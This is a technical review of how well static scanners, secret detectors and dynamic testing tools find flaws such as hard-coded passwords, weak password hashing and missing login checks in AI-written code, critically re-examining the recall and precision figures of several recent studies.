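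Firouzi and Ghafari also state that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers', but the recall and precision they report imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which reverses the order of the two tools. Agreement is a poor measure in any case, because a tool that never reported anything would have matched the reviewers on about 61% of the samples. Precision is a fairer measure. Of the samples CodeQL flagged, 67% were flawed, compared with 39% of all samples, so its reports are informative.

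Both tools might do somewhat better than this. The reviewers labelled only the weakness that each task targeted, but the tools often reported others. It is unclear from the paper whether the precision figures count those reports as false alarms. If they do, some of the false alarms may be real flaws. The remaining flaws were also ones that GPT-4o had failed to notice or fix when it criticised its own code, so they may be harder than average for scanners to find too. In one such sample, the code was meant to restrict where a web page could redirect its visitors, but an attacker could bypass the restriction. GPT-4o often proposed that code as secure, and neither scanner flagged it.

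### When the reference is another model

Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing*, ran a larger test. They gave 148 prompts to five fairly small open models, five times each, and collected 3,700 snippets of Python and C. They then ran four free scanners on every snippet:

| Tool | Snippets flagged | Share of 3,700 |
|---|---|---|
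| Flawfinder | 1,130 | 30.5% |
| Semgrep | 90 | 2.4% |
| Bandit | 45 | 1.2% |
| CodeQL | 3 | 0.1% |
| All four together | 1,266 | 34.2% |
| AI judge | 2,545 | 68.8% |

Flawfinder, which scans only C, accounts for about nine-tenths of the combined total. It flagged two-thirds of the 1,675 C snippets. Only the other tools flagged the remaining 136 snippets in the total, so the scanners together flagged at most 136 of the 2,025 Python snippets, or under 7%. The combined rate of 34.2% is therefore a poor guide for a company that writes its web applications in Python.

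The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each snippet against nine security rules. Each rule describes an attack or a bad practice and how a secure program would handle it. For example, if someone submits a script in a form, the page should display it as harmless text. The judge read the code without running it and decided which rules applied and whether the code broke them.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the scanners detected roughly half as much as the judge. That is correct as a comparison of totals, but it is not a recall of 50%, because the scanners must have flagged some snippets that the judge passed. Flawfinder flagged 823 files for buffer overflows (writing past the end of allotted memory), while the judge found that flaw in only 785 snippets, so the two disagreed on at least 38 files.

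Nobody knows which of them was right, because the judge used as the reference standard is a model. People reviewed only a pilot run of 36 snippets, about 1% of the total. Peng and colleagues say the pilot showed high accuracy but give no figure, and even 36 correct verdicts out of 36 would be compatible with an error rate of around 8%. The judge was also told which type of weakness each prompt was about, which could have made it more likely to report one. If the judge was too strict, the scanners missed less than the totals suggest.

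The three snippets CodeQL flagged, or 0.1%, are a poor estimate of what it can find in AI-written code. It flagged about 20% of Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, nearly 250 times the rate in this test, even though those samples came partly from the same collection of prompts. The two studies used different models, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Peng and colleagues limited the length of each answer, so some programs may have been incomplete. That could have kept CodeQL from analysing them, because it often has to build a C program first. They also mapped each tool's alerts to their nine rules, which may have left some alerts out.

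### Code that passed two scanners

Running a program can settle some of these disagreements, because a successful attack is direct evidence of a flaw. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three collections of security-related code. Between them, the two tools flagged 701 files, and the other 654 passed both.

An AI agent based on GPT-5.4-nano then read the 654 clean files and proposed 394 possible weaknesses in 235 of them. A second agent, using the same model, wrote an attack for each one and ran it in an isolated container with no network access. Each agent worked on every case five times, and a weakness counted as confirmed only if at least three of the five exploit attempts succeeded. The agents confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed both scanners. Including partial successes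 raises the total to 95 files, or 14.5%.

Pourleyli and colleagues warn that this result comes mostly from one dataset. RedCode, a collection of risky code for testing AI agents, accounted for 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. Another 12 came from a set of deliberately vulnerable AI-written programs. In SecurityEval, whose ordinary programming tasks most resemble a developer's requests, only two of the 37 weaknesses proposed by the first agent were confirmed. The researchers therefore call the overall rate an "upper-leaning estimate" and don't offer it as a prediction for ordinary AI-written code.

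They also acknowledge that the same model proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, and that no human checked them. The second agent confirmed all 29 proposals in two categories, both about random numbers that an attacker could predict. Demonstrating this weakness often requires little more than showing that the program uses an ordinary random number generator, and both agents could recognise that from the same line of code. Another 27 confirmed weaknesses let an attacker exhaust the program's memory or computing time. These are real problems, but they are easier to demonstrate than most and often less serious than a stolen customer database.

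In other ways the count is probably too low. The second agent tested only what the first had proposed, and some attacks need a network or other services that the container lacked.

The experiment is weak evidence about recall, since nobody checked whether the 701 flagged files were really flawed. If all of them were, and the 83 were the only flawed files they missed, the two scanners together caught 89% of the flawed files. The true figure could be far lower. Pourleyli and colleagues do show that a clean report from two scanners doesn't mean a file is safe, even from weaknesses that a small model can find and exploit.

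### 80 to 100%, or zero

Detection rates are much higher on older benchmarks, above all one from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for web developers. The OWASP Benchmark has 2,740 Java test cases, of which 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 only look vulnerable. Ameen and colleagues measured a recall of 90% for Semgrep on this benchmark. That is in line with the 80–100% that Konstantinov and Iarlykanova cited as typical in their 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*. They contrasted those rates with 0% on their own collection of 33 flaws.

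The OWASP test cases suit scanners. Each is a small, self-contained program, so the path from source to sink is short. Most of the 11 categories are types of injection or weak cryptography, which scanners have rules for, and none covers missing authentication. The test cases and their answers are also public, so a vendor can adjust its rules to fit them.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Semgrep's recall was 90%, but it flagged 560 of the 1,325 safe programs, or 42%. A tool that flagged every file would have a recall of 100%, so OWASP ranks tools by recall minus the percentage of safe programs flagged. By that measure, Semgrep scores 48 out of 100.

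The 33 flaws are at the other extreme. In one, a web shop accepts single-use discount coupons. One function checks the coupons and removes duplicates, but another applies the discounts from the customer's original list, so a customer who enters the same coupon twice gets the discount twice. Taint analysis checks whether input passes through validation before it reaches a sink, and here it does. But the program validates one list and uses another, and according to Konstantinov and Iarlykanova, today's tools don't model that difference. All 33 flaws involve a similar mismatch, such as checking one identity and acting on another.

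Konstantinov and Iarlykanova say they built the collection as basic security training and did not try to fool anybody. But they chose kinds of flaw that have no standard rules, so a result near zero was likely. Their slides don't name the scanners they tested. With only 33 examples, detecting none is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9% on such flaws. Their headline, a 0% detection rate on "realistic vulnerabilities", is too broad, because SQL injection is also realistic and scanners do find it.

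Two other tests used small applications with a wider mix of flaws. Gnieciak and Szandala put 63 vulnerabilities into ten C# projects, each only a few thousand characters long. SonarQube, a widely used code-quality tool, found 13 of them, CodeQL 21 and Snyk Code, a commercial scanner that also uses machine learning, 42. (Their published averages are lower, at 19%, 28% and 52%, because they give a project with one flaw as much weight as a project with 13.)

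Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, used 26 Python web applications that other people had written as deliberately vulnerable teaching material. They labelled 676 vulnerabilities by hand, along with 120 pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. This table shows recall in the four tests that name their tools and have a ground truth:

| Test | Code | Semgrep | CodeQL | Snyk Code | SonarQube |
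|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameen and colleagues | 2,740 synthetic Java programs | 90% | – | – | – |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | 1,080 Python samples by GPT-4o | 54% | 34% | – | – |
| Gnieciak and Szandala | 10 tiny C# projects | – | 33% | 67% | 21% |
| Pellew and Raza | 26 Python teaching applications | 17.5% | – | 16.7% | 6.5% |

Pellew and Raza sell a scanner that came first in their ranking, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and sixth when they weighted the two equally. They disclose the conflict of interest and have published their labels, the tools' raw reports and the scoring code, so a rival could check the work. Under their strict matching rule, a report counts only if it gives the right file, an accepted CWE number and a line within ten of the labelled code. A scanner that correctly describes a flaw but points to a more distant line is scored with both a miss and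 a false alarm, so the low figures may partly reflect where tools place their reports.

Artificial benchmarks do have the advantage of reliable labels. *ROMEO* (2021) describes Juliet, a suite of synthetic programs from NIST, as "almost by definition always labeled correctly", because its creators put the flaws there. Collections of real vulnerabilities have no such guarantee, and Pellew and Raza cite a study that found more than 40% of the entries in some existing datasets mislabelled. So the OWASP figure is probably an accurate measure, but only of how well a scanner recognises textbook flaws in short programs.

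Each of these numbers depends on which flaws the tester chose. Almost all of OWASP's flaws are kinds that scanners have rules for, while none of Konstantinov and Iarlykanova's are. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures are the best available guide to what a company's scanner misses in AI-written code, because they come from samples of such code judged by humans. But those samples are short answers to separate tasks, and the result for the teaching applications suggests that recall could be lower in larger programs.

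### The case for scanners

Static analysis is still worth running, in part because it is much faster than review by AI agents. Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds to check all 1,355 of Pourleyli and colleagues' files. The first AI agent needed about ten and a half hours to read the remaining 654 files five times each, and the attacks took another 18 hours. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports 30 to 90 seconds per file for open models on a local server. At that rate, one pass through a project with 1,000 files would take between 8 and 25 hours, too long to run on every commit.

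Scanners aren't always faster than language models. On Gnieciak and Szandala's tiny projects, GPT-4.1 answered in 4 to 18 seconds, faster than any of the three scanners, and CodeQL took more than three minutes each time. But scanners are also cheap. SonarQube has a free edition, and in 2025 team plans for CodeQL and Snyk Code cost $4 and $25 a month per developer. Pellew and Raza put the cost of a scan with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $83 per 100,000 lines of code, but the model found half of the vulnerabilities in their study, nearly three times Semgrep's share.

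Rule-based scanners are also repeatable. With the same rules, a scanner gives the same reports on the same code, so a company can block a release because of a report and later confirm that a fix has removed the cause. A language model may give a different answer the next day, or none. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of Pellew and Raza's 26 applications, while the three conventional scanners each completed 25 or 26.

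False alarms can be a problem, but their frequency varies widely. In the C# projects, 13 of SonarQube's 15 reports were correct, as were 21 of CodeQL's 26. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) also found fewer false alarms than expected in a Java application. But in the teaching applications, only about one in five of Semgrep's reports matched a labelled flaw.

The open models in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* did no better in this respect, and the paper calls their accuracy "disastrously low". A model may be more useful as a filter for a scanner's reports. Ameen and colleagues had a model review Semgrep's reports on the OWASP Benchmark, and it cut the false alarms from 560 to 64 but also discarded 40 of the 1,273 correct reports. Filtering makes the reports easier to read but doesn't raise recall, because it can't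 add flaws that the scanner missed.

The defenders' best answer to low recall is that companies mostly use the tool's built-in rules. Despite their 0% result, Konstantinov and Iarlykanova recommend keeping static analysis and writing custom rules for it. For the coupon flaw, they show a short Semgrep rule that requires developers to replace the original list with the checked one immediately after the check. The rule enforces a habit that prevents the flaw, so it doesn't need to recognise the flaw itself, and it works however a developer or an AI model writes the rest of the program.

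People can write custom rules only for mistakes they have anticipated, and Konstantinov and Iarlykanova complain that existing tools make such rules "unreasonably hard" to write. Some of their own rules are limited, such as one that checks only one function deep. They give no detection rates for their rules, so it isn't clear how much a company could improve its scanner's recall by adding custom rules.

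## Hard-coded secrets and weak hashing

The source code of the shop's staff page contains both the database password and the call to MD5. A tool can find them without any information about who should see the customer list, and MITRE grades static analysis "High" for detecting both flaws. Scanners therefore catch keys with a recognisable format, and hash functions on a list of bad ones, more easily than a missing login. This is much less true of ordinary passwords, or of good hash functions with bad settings.

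### How a scanner recognises a secret

Many providers issue keys in a fixed format. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) give the pattern for keys from Stripe, a payment company, as a prefix such as "sk_live_" followed by 10 to 32 letters and digits. Hardly anything else in a program matches this pattern, although a dummy key with only ones after the prefix does.

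Other keys have no prefix. A key for the fitness app Strava is just 40 letters and digits, so a scanner may report such a string only if the word "strava" is nearby. Rules like this make more mistakes. TruffleHog, a free secret scanner, had one for the code-hosting service GitLab that reported "add-a-file-using-the-", part of a web address in GitLab's documentation, as an access token.

Where no format applies, scanners often measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

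H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that one character makes up, and the sum runs over all the different characters. *Rare Not Random*, a post by the maintainer of Gitleaks, another free scanner, uses the password "U@kkf8fo!!" as an example. Four of its characters occur once (p = 0.1) and three occur twice (p = 0.2), so:

H = 4 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 3 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.33 + 1.39 = 2.72

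Gitleaks requires a score of 3.5 for strings of no known format, so it would discard this one, which is too short to reach that score. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, which is 3.32 for ten characters, even if they are random. MITRE's example password, "tiger", scores 2.32.

Long strings cause the opposite error. Basak and colleagues compare "ThisIsAReallyLongString" with a 47-character string that looks like a real key. By the formula, the plain words score 4.09 and the key 4.12, so no cut-off would usefully separate them. (The paper gives 4.11 and 4.08, apparently the wrong way round.)

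Some scanners also check whether a suspected key is live. TruffleHog, for example, sends a suspected Amazon cloud key to Amazon with a request to identify the account. In Basak and colleagues' test, such checks cut TruffleHog's reports from about 91,000 to 611 and raised its precision from 6% to 90%. But they also cut the number of correct reports from 5,426 to about 550. Some of the missing reports were probably for keys that their owners had already cancelled, which are reasonable to leave out. Others may have been for services that TruffleHog couldn't query. GitGuardian, which sells a secret scanner, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that teams that prioritise only verified secrets miss 46% of the critical ones.

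Ordinary passwords are harder for a scanner to recognise than a provider's keys. They have no standard format, people often build them from words, and there may be no public service that can confirm they are valid. The scanner has to rely on context, such as a variable called "password", but that word also appears in login forms, error messages and tests.

Hard-coded secrets may be harder to detect in AI-written code. A model seldom has the company's real credentials, so a password it hard-codes is often invented. If the shop releases the page with an invented administrator password, anyone who reads the code can log in. But the password may look just like the harmless placeholders that scanners are designed to ignore.

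### Nine scanners on one benchmark

Basak and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of secret scanners. They used SecretBench, a collection of 818 public code repositories in which two people labelled 97,479 suspicious strings by hand. Of these, 15,084 were real secrets, or 4,457 after removing duplicates. Recall in the table is the share of those 4,457 that a tool found at least once in the right repository. The last column gives recall for only the 60 that were passwords.

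| Tool | Precision | Recall, all secrets | Recall, passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 85% |
| SpectralOps | under 1% | 67% | 55% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 17% |
| Commercial X (name withheld) | 25% | 48% | 57% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| Whispers | under 1% | 38% | 18% |
| GitHub's scanner | 75% | 36% | 23% |
| git-secrets | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% | 15% |

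These results are old, from 2022 and 2023 versions of the tools, but recall varied greatly by type of secret. The median was 46% for all secrets and 18% for passwords. Passwords had little effect on the overall figures because they made up only about 1% of the secrets.

Private keys, by contrast, made up 63%. These are long blocks of text that usually start with a line labeling them as private keys, and Gitleaks found 99% of them, compared with 69% of everything else. A company whose developers never commit private keys but do hard-code passwords and access tokens should expect results closer to 69%, and much lower with most tools.

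Gitleaks also had an advantage, because SecretBench used it and TruffleHog to collect the candidate strings. A secret that both tools missed had little chance of getting into the benchmark, so the measured recall of both is probably too high. These omissions also make the other tools' precision look worse than it is, because a report of a real secret that SecretBench lacks counts as a false alarm. *AssetHarvester* (2024) reports 86 such secrets.

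Many of the misses had mundane causes. ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, though HTML was the fourth most common file type for real secrets in the benchmark. Whispers' rules had not been updated since August 2021. A company can fix these problems by changing tools or settings. False alarms are harder to tolerate. SpectralOps raised 1.5 million alerts, nearly 1,900 per repository, and no team will read that many.

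### Newer measurements

Later work has mostly tried to replace entropy with a better measure. *Rare Not Random* proposes measuring how unusual a string is by dividing its length by the number of tokens a language model splits it into. Common words are single tokens, while unfamiliar strings break into many small pieces and so score lower. "Hello World" scores 3.7, while "U@kkf8fo!!" breaks into seven tokens and scores 1.4. Strings below about 2.5 count as possible secrets.

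The maintainer built this filter into Betterleaks, a successor to Gitleaks, and tested it on CredData, a public dataset with about 12,400 real secrets. Recall was 87% and precision 91%, compared with 69% and 89% when he used entropy instead of the new filter. The improvement is large, but he was testing his own tool with a scoring script that an AI model had written, and he suspects that some of the dataset's labels are wrong. He also concedes that the filter does badly on passwords like "password123" because they are close to natural language.

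Another approach uses patterns to find suspicious strings and a language model to decide which are real secrets. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, 2025) tested this with a small fine-tuned model and reported an F1 score of 0.985 on a benchmark of 818 repositories, the same number as in SecretBench. The score measures how well the model sorts candidates, so it probably doesn't count secrets that the patterns missed.

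*AssetHarvester* is more promising for passwords because it doesn't depend on how random they look. It follows values through the program to find the database or other asset that a secret protects. On the shop's staff page, the password ends up in a database connection, which identifies it as a secret even if it is "tiger". The tool reached 90% recall and 92% precision, while nine ordinary scanners stayed below 41% recall and 50% precision on the same task. Its creators did the testing, and I expect lower figures on anyone else's code.

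The worst recent results for secret scanners come from code that companies had already released. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined about 2,000 web assets of one large organisation and found that 113 of them sent live credentials to visitors' browsers, even though the organisation scanned for secrets before release. Some credentials enter a program only when a company builds or runs it, so a scan of the source code can't find them.

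Gorijala then ran nine scanners on a set of 194 such credentials. TruffleHog did best among the conventional tools, with 37% recall and 90% precision. Gorijala had added six rules to it for the most common credential types in the set. On a subset of 129 credentials, those rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7% to 50%, so a company that relies on default settings may miss most of the credentials it could find. SecretFinder, with the same six rules, made 63 correct reports and 1,402 false ones, largely because file fingerprints and other identifiers in finished web code look like keys.

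SecretSifter, which Gorijala developed, had the highest recall, at 78%. Its headline count is 151 credentials, but its breakdown by type adds up to 189. Gorijala attributes the difference to credentials with several labels, but the type totals for the whole set add up to exactly 194, the number of credentials in it, so multiple labels can't explain the gap. The breakdowns for the other eight tools match their headline counts. None of those eight found any of the three user passwords in the set, though three cases are too few to estimate a rate. An AI model extracted the ground truth and an analyst reviewed it, and all of it came from a single organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud.

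### Secrets in AI-written code

None of these tests used code from AI models. The closest measurement is from Peng and colleagues, whose AI judge found hard-coded credentials in 651 of the 823 snippets to which the check applied. The four general static tools caught 44 of those, or 7%.

That is a poor result for a flaw that MITRE considers easy to find, but it is weak evidence about secret scanning because the study included no dedicated secret scanner. The judge may also have been strict about what counted as a flaw. Benchmark prompts give a model no real credentials to use, so the models probably invented many of the 651. A person might call some of them flaws and others obvious placeholders, and nobody has checked how the judge separated the two.

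Real-world AI-assisted code seems to leak secrets more often than average. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The model may not be the cause, since AI-assisted commits could be longer or connect to more outside services, and, as GitGuardian points out, a person still decides what to accept and publish. GitGuardian also counted only the secrets its own scanner detects.

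### Why fast hashes fail for passwords

A fast hash endangers random passwords as well as common ones. An eight-character password of random lower-case letters and digits has 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities. A thief can try all of them in under five minutes at the ten billion guesses a second assumed earlier for a fast function such as MD5, compared with nearly nine years at the ten thousand a second assumed for the slow function.

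Andersson and Monperrus (2026) recount in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* that experts have considered MD5 insecure since 2004 because attackers can construct collisions, pairs of inputs with the same hash. Collisions matter for uses such as digital signatures, but they don't help a thief recover a password from its hash. What helps the thief is MD5's speed, which it shares with newer functions such as SHA-256 that have no known collisions.

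Code can pass a rule that bans MD5 and still store passwords insecurely. If a developer replaces MD5 with SHA-256, the warning disappears, but an attacker can still test password guesses quickly.

Even the right function can be too fast if it is configured badly. PBKDF2, one of MITRE's recommended remedies, repeats a fast hash as many times as the developer specifies. If an attacker can make ten billion guesses a second against one round, a million rounds reduce that to ten thousand, and a password that took five minutes to guess would take about nine years. The number of rounds may not appear in the program, because the developer can leave it at the library's default. Andersson and Monperrus cite crypto-js, a JavaScript library whose default was one round. A scanner that looks only for the names of bad functions would not flag code that used this default.

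The ban on MD5 also flags uses that have nothing to do with security. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022) calls such reports effective false positives, since they are correct but developers won't act on them. If most of the reports are like that, developers may stop reading them and miss the one about MD5 in the login code.

A stricter alternative is to list the secure uses and report everything else, as the Java tool CogniCrypt does. Earlier studies measured its precision at 85% to 94%. Such a rule can reject SHA-256 for passwords, or PBKDF2 with too few rounds, even if nobody has listed those mistakes. But a tool that checks calls to hash functions has nothing to check if the program stores passwords in plain text. This matters for DeepSeek-R1's web application because CrowdStrike's 35% figure combines builds that hashed passwords insecurely with builds that did not hash them at all.

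### How often tools detect weak hashing

Few published studies give detection rates for weak hashing. The clearest rates are in *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (2024), which tested ChatGPT and CryptoGuard, a static analysis tool for Java. CryptoGuard found every weak hash function, with 86% precision, but only 71% of the cases with too few hashing rounds, with 83% precision. With prompts the researchers had refined for the task, ChatGPT also found every weak hash function and 90% of the cases with too few rounds.

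The order makes sense because a function's name is easier to check than a number that may come from elsewhere in the program. The exact rates are not very reliable, because the test may have included very few cases. Five correct reports, two misses and one false alarm would give exactly CryptoGuard's percentages for too few rounds. If the test had only seven real cases of this flaw, the true recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%.

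Andersson and Monperrus ran a much larger test, but without a ground truth. They used CodeQL, Snyk Code and two Go-specific tools, Gopher and Gosec, to scan 328 open-source projects that depend on cryptography. Three of the tools reported insecure algorithms: Gopher 498 times, Gosec 584 and Snyk Code 1,259. CodeQL had no rule for them in this test. The counts differ partly because Gosec reports the line that imports MD5, not each use of it. None of the tools determined whether a use mattered for security.

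Only Gopher had rules for the settings that make password hashing slow and hard to precompute. It reported too few rounds 59 times, short salts 18 times and predictable salts 13 times, together about 1% of the 7,473 reports from all four tools. All three rules are rated "Low" severity, so a company that reads only the serious warnings would miss them. Gopher also failed to analyse 75 of the projects. Across all types of misuse, the four tools agreed on just 1.3% of the locations they flagged, partly because their rules differ so much.

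For Python, the evidence is limited to a few missed cases. In the files that had passed both Bandit and Semgrep, Pourleyli and colleagues' first AI agent proposed 14 cases of CWE-916, password hashing that takes too little computation, and the second confirmed nine. Neither scanner reported CWE-916 in any of the 1,355 files. The scanners may have reported some weak hashes under another CWE number, but that can't explain the nine confirmed cases, because they reported nothing in those files.

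The scanners' recall can't be calculated from the nine misses alone, because nobody counted the weak password hashes in the files that the scanners did flag. No person checked the nine misses either.

Peng and colleagues' judge found weak cryptography, a category that includes more than password hashing, in 337 of 472 relevant snippets. They don't report how many of the 337 the static tools caught. Of those 337 snippets, 192 (57%) also had a hard-coded credential, compared with 26% of all the snippets in which the judge found a flaw. Both mistakes are likely when a model is asked for login code, so the overlap isn't surprising, but a reviewer who finds one has good reason to look for the other.

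The table collects the measured rates. A dash means that the study did not measure recall.

| Test | Flaw | Tool | Recall | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | Secrets of all kinds in repositories | Gitleaks | 88% | Human labels on strings that Gitleaks helped collect |
| Basak and colleagues | Passwords in repositories | Median of nine secret scanners | 18% | The same labels |
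| Gorijala | Secrets in code sent to browsers | TruffleHog with added rules | 37% | AI extraction and an analyst |
| Peng and colleagues | Credentials in AI-written code | Four general static tools | 7% | AI judge |
| Peng and colleagues | Credentials in AI-written code | Dedicated secret scanner | – | AI judge |
| *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* | Weak hash function in Java | CryptoGuard | 100% | Labelled cases, probably few |
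| *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* | Too few rounds in Java | CryptoGuard | 71% | Labelled cases, possibly seven |
| Andersson and Monperrus | Weak hashing in Go | Four static tools | – | None |
| Pourleyli and colleagues | Weak password hashing in Python | Bandit and Semgrep | – | AI-run attacks on 14 suspected cases |
| Peng and colleagues | Weak cryptography in AI-written code | Four general static tools | – | AI judge |

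## Missing authentication and dynamic testing

Unlike a hard-coded key or a call to MD5, which a tool can find in the code, the flaw on the shop's staff page is a missing login check. To report it, a tool needs a basis for requiring a check there, usually information about which pages the shop meant to keep private.

### Nothing to match

Taint analysis can find SQL injection because the flaw follows a recognisable pattern. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suspected Until Inspected* that a missing access check has no such pattern for a rule to describe. Access checks also vary. A program may compare a record's owner with the current user, limit the database query to that user's records, call a permission function, confirm that the record belongs to something the user may already open, or admit only certain roles. The code for each check differs between languages and frameworks,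 and it may be several files away from the page it protects. A tool has to rule out every kind of check before it can conclude that the staff page has none.

A tool that confirms an authorization check exists can still miss that the check is wrong. In a popular business-intelligence platform, Yang and colleagues found a flaw in the function that deletes access tokens, the credentials that other programs use to connect. The function checks whether the user may delete a token with a given owner, but it fills in the current user as the owner instead of looking up the real one, so the check always passes. Any user who learns the identifier of somebody else's token can delete it. When they showed the code to a language model and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none.

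Peng and colleagues tested four static tools on AI-written snippets. Their AI judge decided that an access check was relevant to 848 snippets and missing from 536 (63%). The tools caught none of the 536. They classify the flaw as missing authorization (CWE-862), but their one-line rule, that the program should reject an "unauth. user", fits a missing login equally well.

Some of the 536 may not be real flaws, since a short snippet can't show whether the rest of the product would require a login. But even if only half are real, the tools still missed every one of those. This is probably more because they lack rules for missing checks than because AI wrote the code.

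Some static tools have rules for missing authentication (CWE-306). In the 75 web applications that Qadir et al. scanned, Snyk reported it 89 times and SonarQube 45 times. Nobody checked how many of those reports were correct.

### Crawl, log in, send, judge

Dynamic testing doesn't have to recognise an authentication check in the code, so the language and framework don't matter. But the scanner still has to find the page and interpret the response.

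Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, examined where this process fails. They built WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site with 16 vulnerabilities, and ran 11 scanners on it in three set-ups. In the first, each scanner received only the address of the home page. In the second, it also had a valid user name and password, and in the third, a person first showed it how to reach the vulnerable pages. All 11 scanners missed the same eight vulnerabilities in every set-up, while a group of students with average security skills found all but one of the 16. The tools are 16 years old, so the detection rates are out of date, but the reasons for the failures are still useful because scanners still go through the same steps.

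The scanner first crawls the site, following links from the home page and collecting every form and address that accepts input. If no public page links to the shop's staff page, the scanner may never request it. It can also miss links hidden by JavaScript, and forms may reject its made-up entries. WackoPicko had a calendar in which every day linked to the next, and one scanner ran out of memory trying to visit them all. No scanner uploaded a picture without a person's help, so none could reach the vulnerability in the upload function on its own.

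Next, the scanner has to log in, or it will test only the public part of the site. Five of the 11 scanners created an account, but only one of them used it to visit vulnerable pages behind the login without further help. A scanner can also log itself out by accident without detecting it. Missing authentication complicates this step because the scanner must request the staff page while logged out to show that anyone can open it, but may first have to log in as staff to find the page.

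The scanner then sends inputs likely to trigger a flaw, such as text with a special meaning in a database command. These inputs help find injection flaws, but an ordinary value may be enough to expose an access flaw. WackoPicko's home page linked to a sample profile with the user number 1 in its address. Anyone could open other people's profiles by changing the number, even without an account. Only three scanners tried another number, and one of those tried a number that worked.

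Finally, the scanner has to judge the response. SQL injection often produces a database error or a telltale delay, but an open admin page returns the same normal page an administrator would receive. WackoPicko sold high-quality versions of its photos, but anyone with a photo's address could open it without paying or logging in. After a person had guided the scanners to it, ten of the 11 requested the photo at least once, and one made 270 requests. None reported the flaw, because nothing in the response indicated that the photo was supposed to be private.

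An application's responses can also be misleading. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) describes an application that received an unauthorised request to delete a user and responded with a redirect, giving no clear sign that the request had succeeded. Another application confirmed a change to an administrator's account but had changed nothing, because the account number didn't exist.

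A scanner might find an open admin page because the site serves it to visitors who haven't logged in. Weak password hashing normally doesn't change what visitors receive, so a scanner would miss it even if it crawled every page.

### Reports on 75 applications

Qadir et al.'s results look like a triumph for dynamic testing of access control. ZAP, a free scanner, reported vulnerabilities in the category "broken access control" in all 75 applications, while the four static tools reported none. But the category, which comes from OWASP's list of the ten most serious web risks, covers much more than missing logins. Qadir et al. list ZAP's reports for one application, an employee-records system, and 47 of them are in this category:

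| What ZAP reported | Reports |
|---|---|
| SQL injection | 14 |
| Headers that reveal the server's software | 13 |
| Forms without protection against submissions from other sites | 9 |
| Folders whose contents anyone can list | 9 |
| A weak cookie setting | 2 |

The open folders come closest to a missing login, but none of the 47 findings is a report that a page lacks one. No dynamic tool reported a finding under CWE-306, the identifier for missing authentication, in any of the 75 applications.

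The counts for missing authorization are harder to interpret. ZAP reported it 578 times and Snyk 862 times, but Qadir et al. classify missing authorization as broken access control, a category in which they credit the static tools with finding nothing. Snyk's reports could have come from at most six applications, which would average at least about 144 per application. Snyk's total also matches the weakness's identifier, CWE-862, so it may be an error. Even if both counts of reports are correct, they don't measure recall.

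### Three applications built by AI

A benchmark from ProjectDiscovery, a security company, addresses the question more directly because it tests both kinds of scanner on complete AI-written applications. Chaddha and Cao describe in *Inside the benchmark* how the company had three AI coding tools build a patient portal, a banking app and an insurance-claims system, each with 4,500 to 12,400 lines of code. Each tool received three prompts in sequence, and nobody corrected the results. The second prompt asked for a login and five roles, and specified what each role could do. In the banking app, for example, a branch manager may freeze customers' accounts.

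Four products then examined the applications, and the company's researchers reviewed every report by hand. They confirmed 74 different flaws, eight of them critical and 13 high in severity.

| | Neo | Claude Code | Invicti | Snyk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it examined | Code and running application | Code | Running application | Code |
| Critical or high flaws found, of 21 | 21 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
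| All flaws found, of 74 | 66 | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 5 | 24 | 10 | 5 |

Neo is ProjectDiscovery's own product, an AI system that reads the code and then tries attacks on the running application. The company also wrote the prompts, chose the competitors and decided which reports were correct. It has published the applications, their settings and the list of confirmed flaws, so an independent group could repeat the test. It has also invited other developers to run their scanners on the applications.

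The total of 74 flaws excludes any that all four products missed, so every recall figure is probably too high. Counting this way particularly favours Neo, which was the only product to find 24 of the flaws. Without Neo in the test, the list would have had 50 flaws, and Claude Code would have found 82% of them instead of 55%. Neo also found four of the 74 in follow-up testing after ProjectDiscovery published its first results, and Chaddha and Cao don't mention a second round for the other products.

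None of this explains why Snyk and Invicti scored zero. Missed flaws could only lower their recall, and the critical ones were serious. The banking program did not compare refunds on disputed transactions with the original amount, so a reviewer could approve one of $999,999.99. The insurance system let users keep working in their existing sessions after an administrator had deactivated their accounts. With only 21 critical or high flaws, a tool that found none could still have a true detection rate of up to about 13%, or more if flaws in the same application tend to resemble one another.

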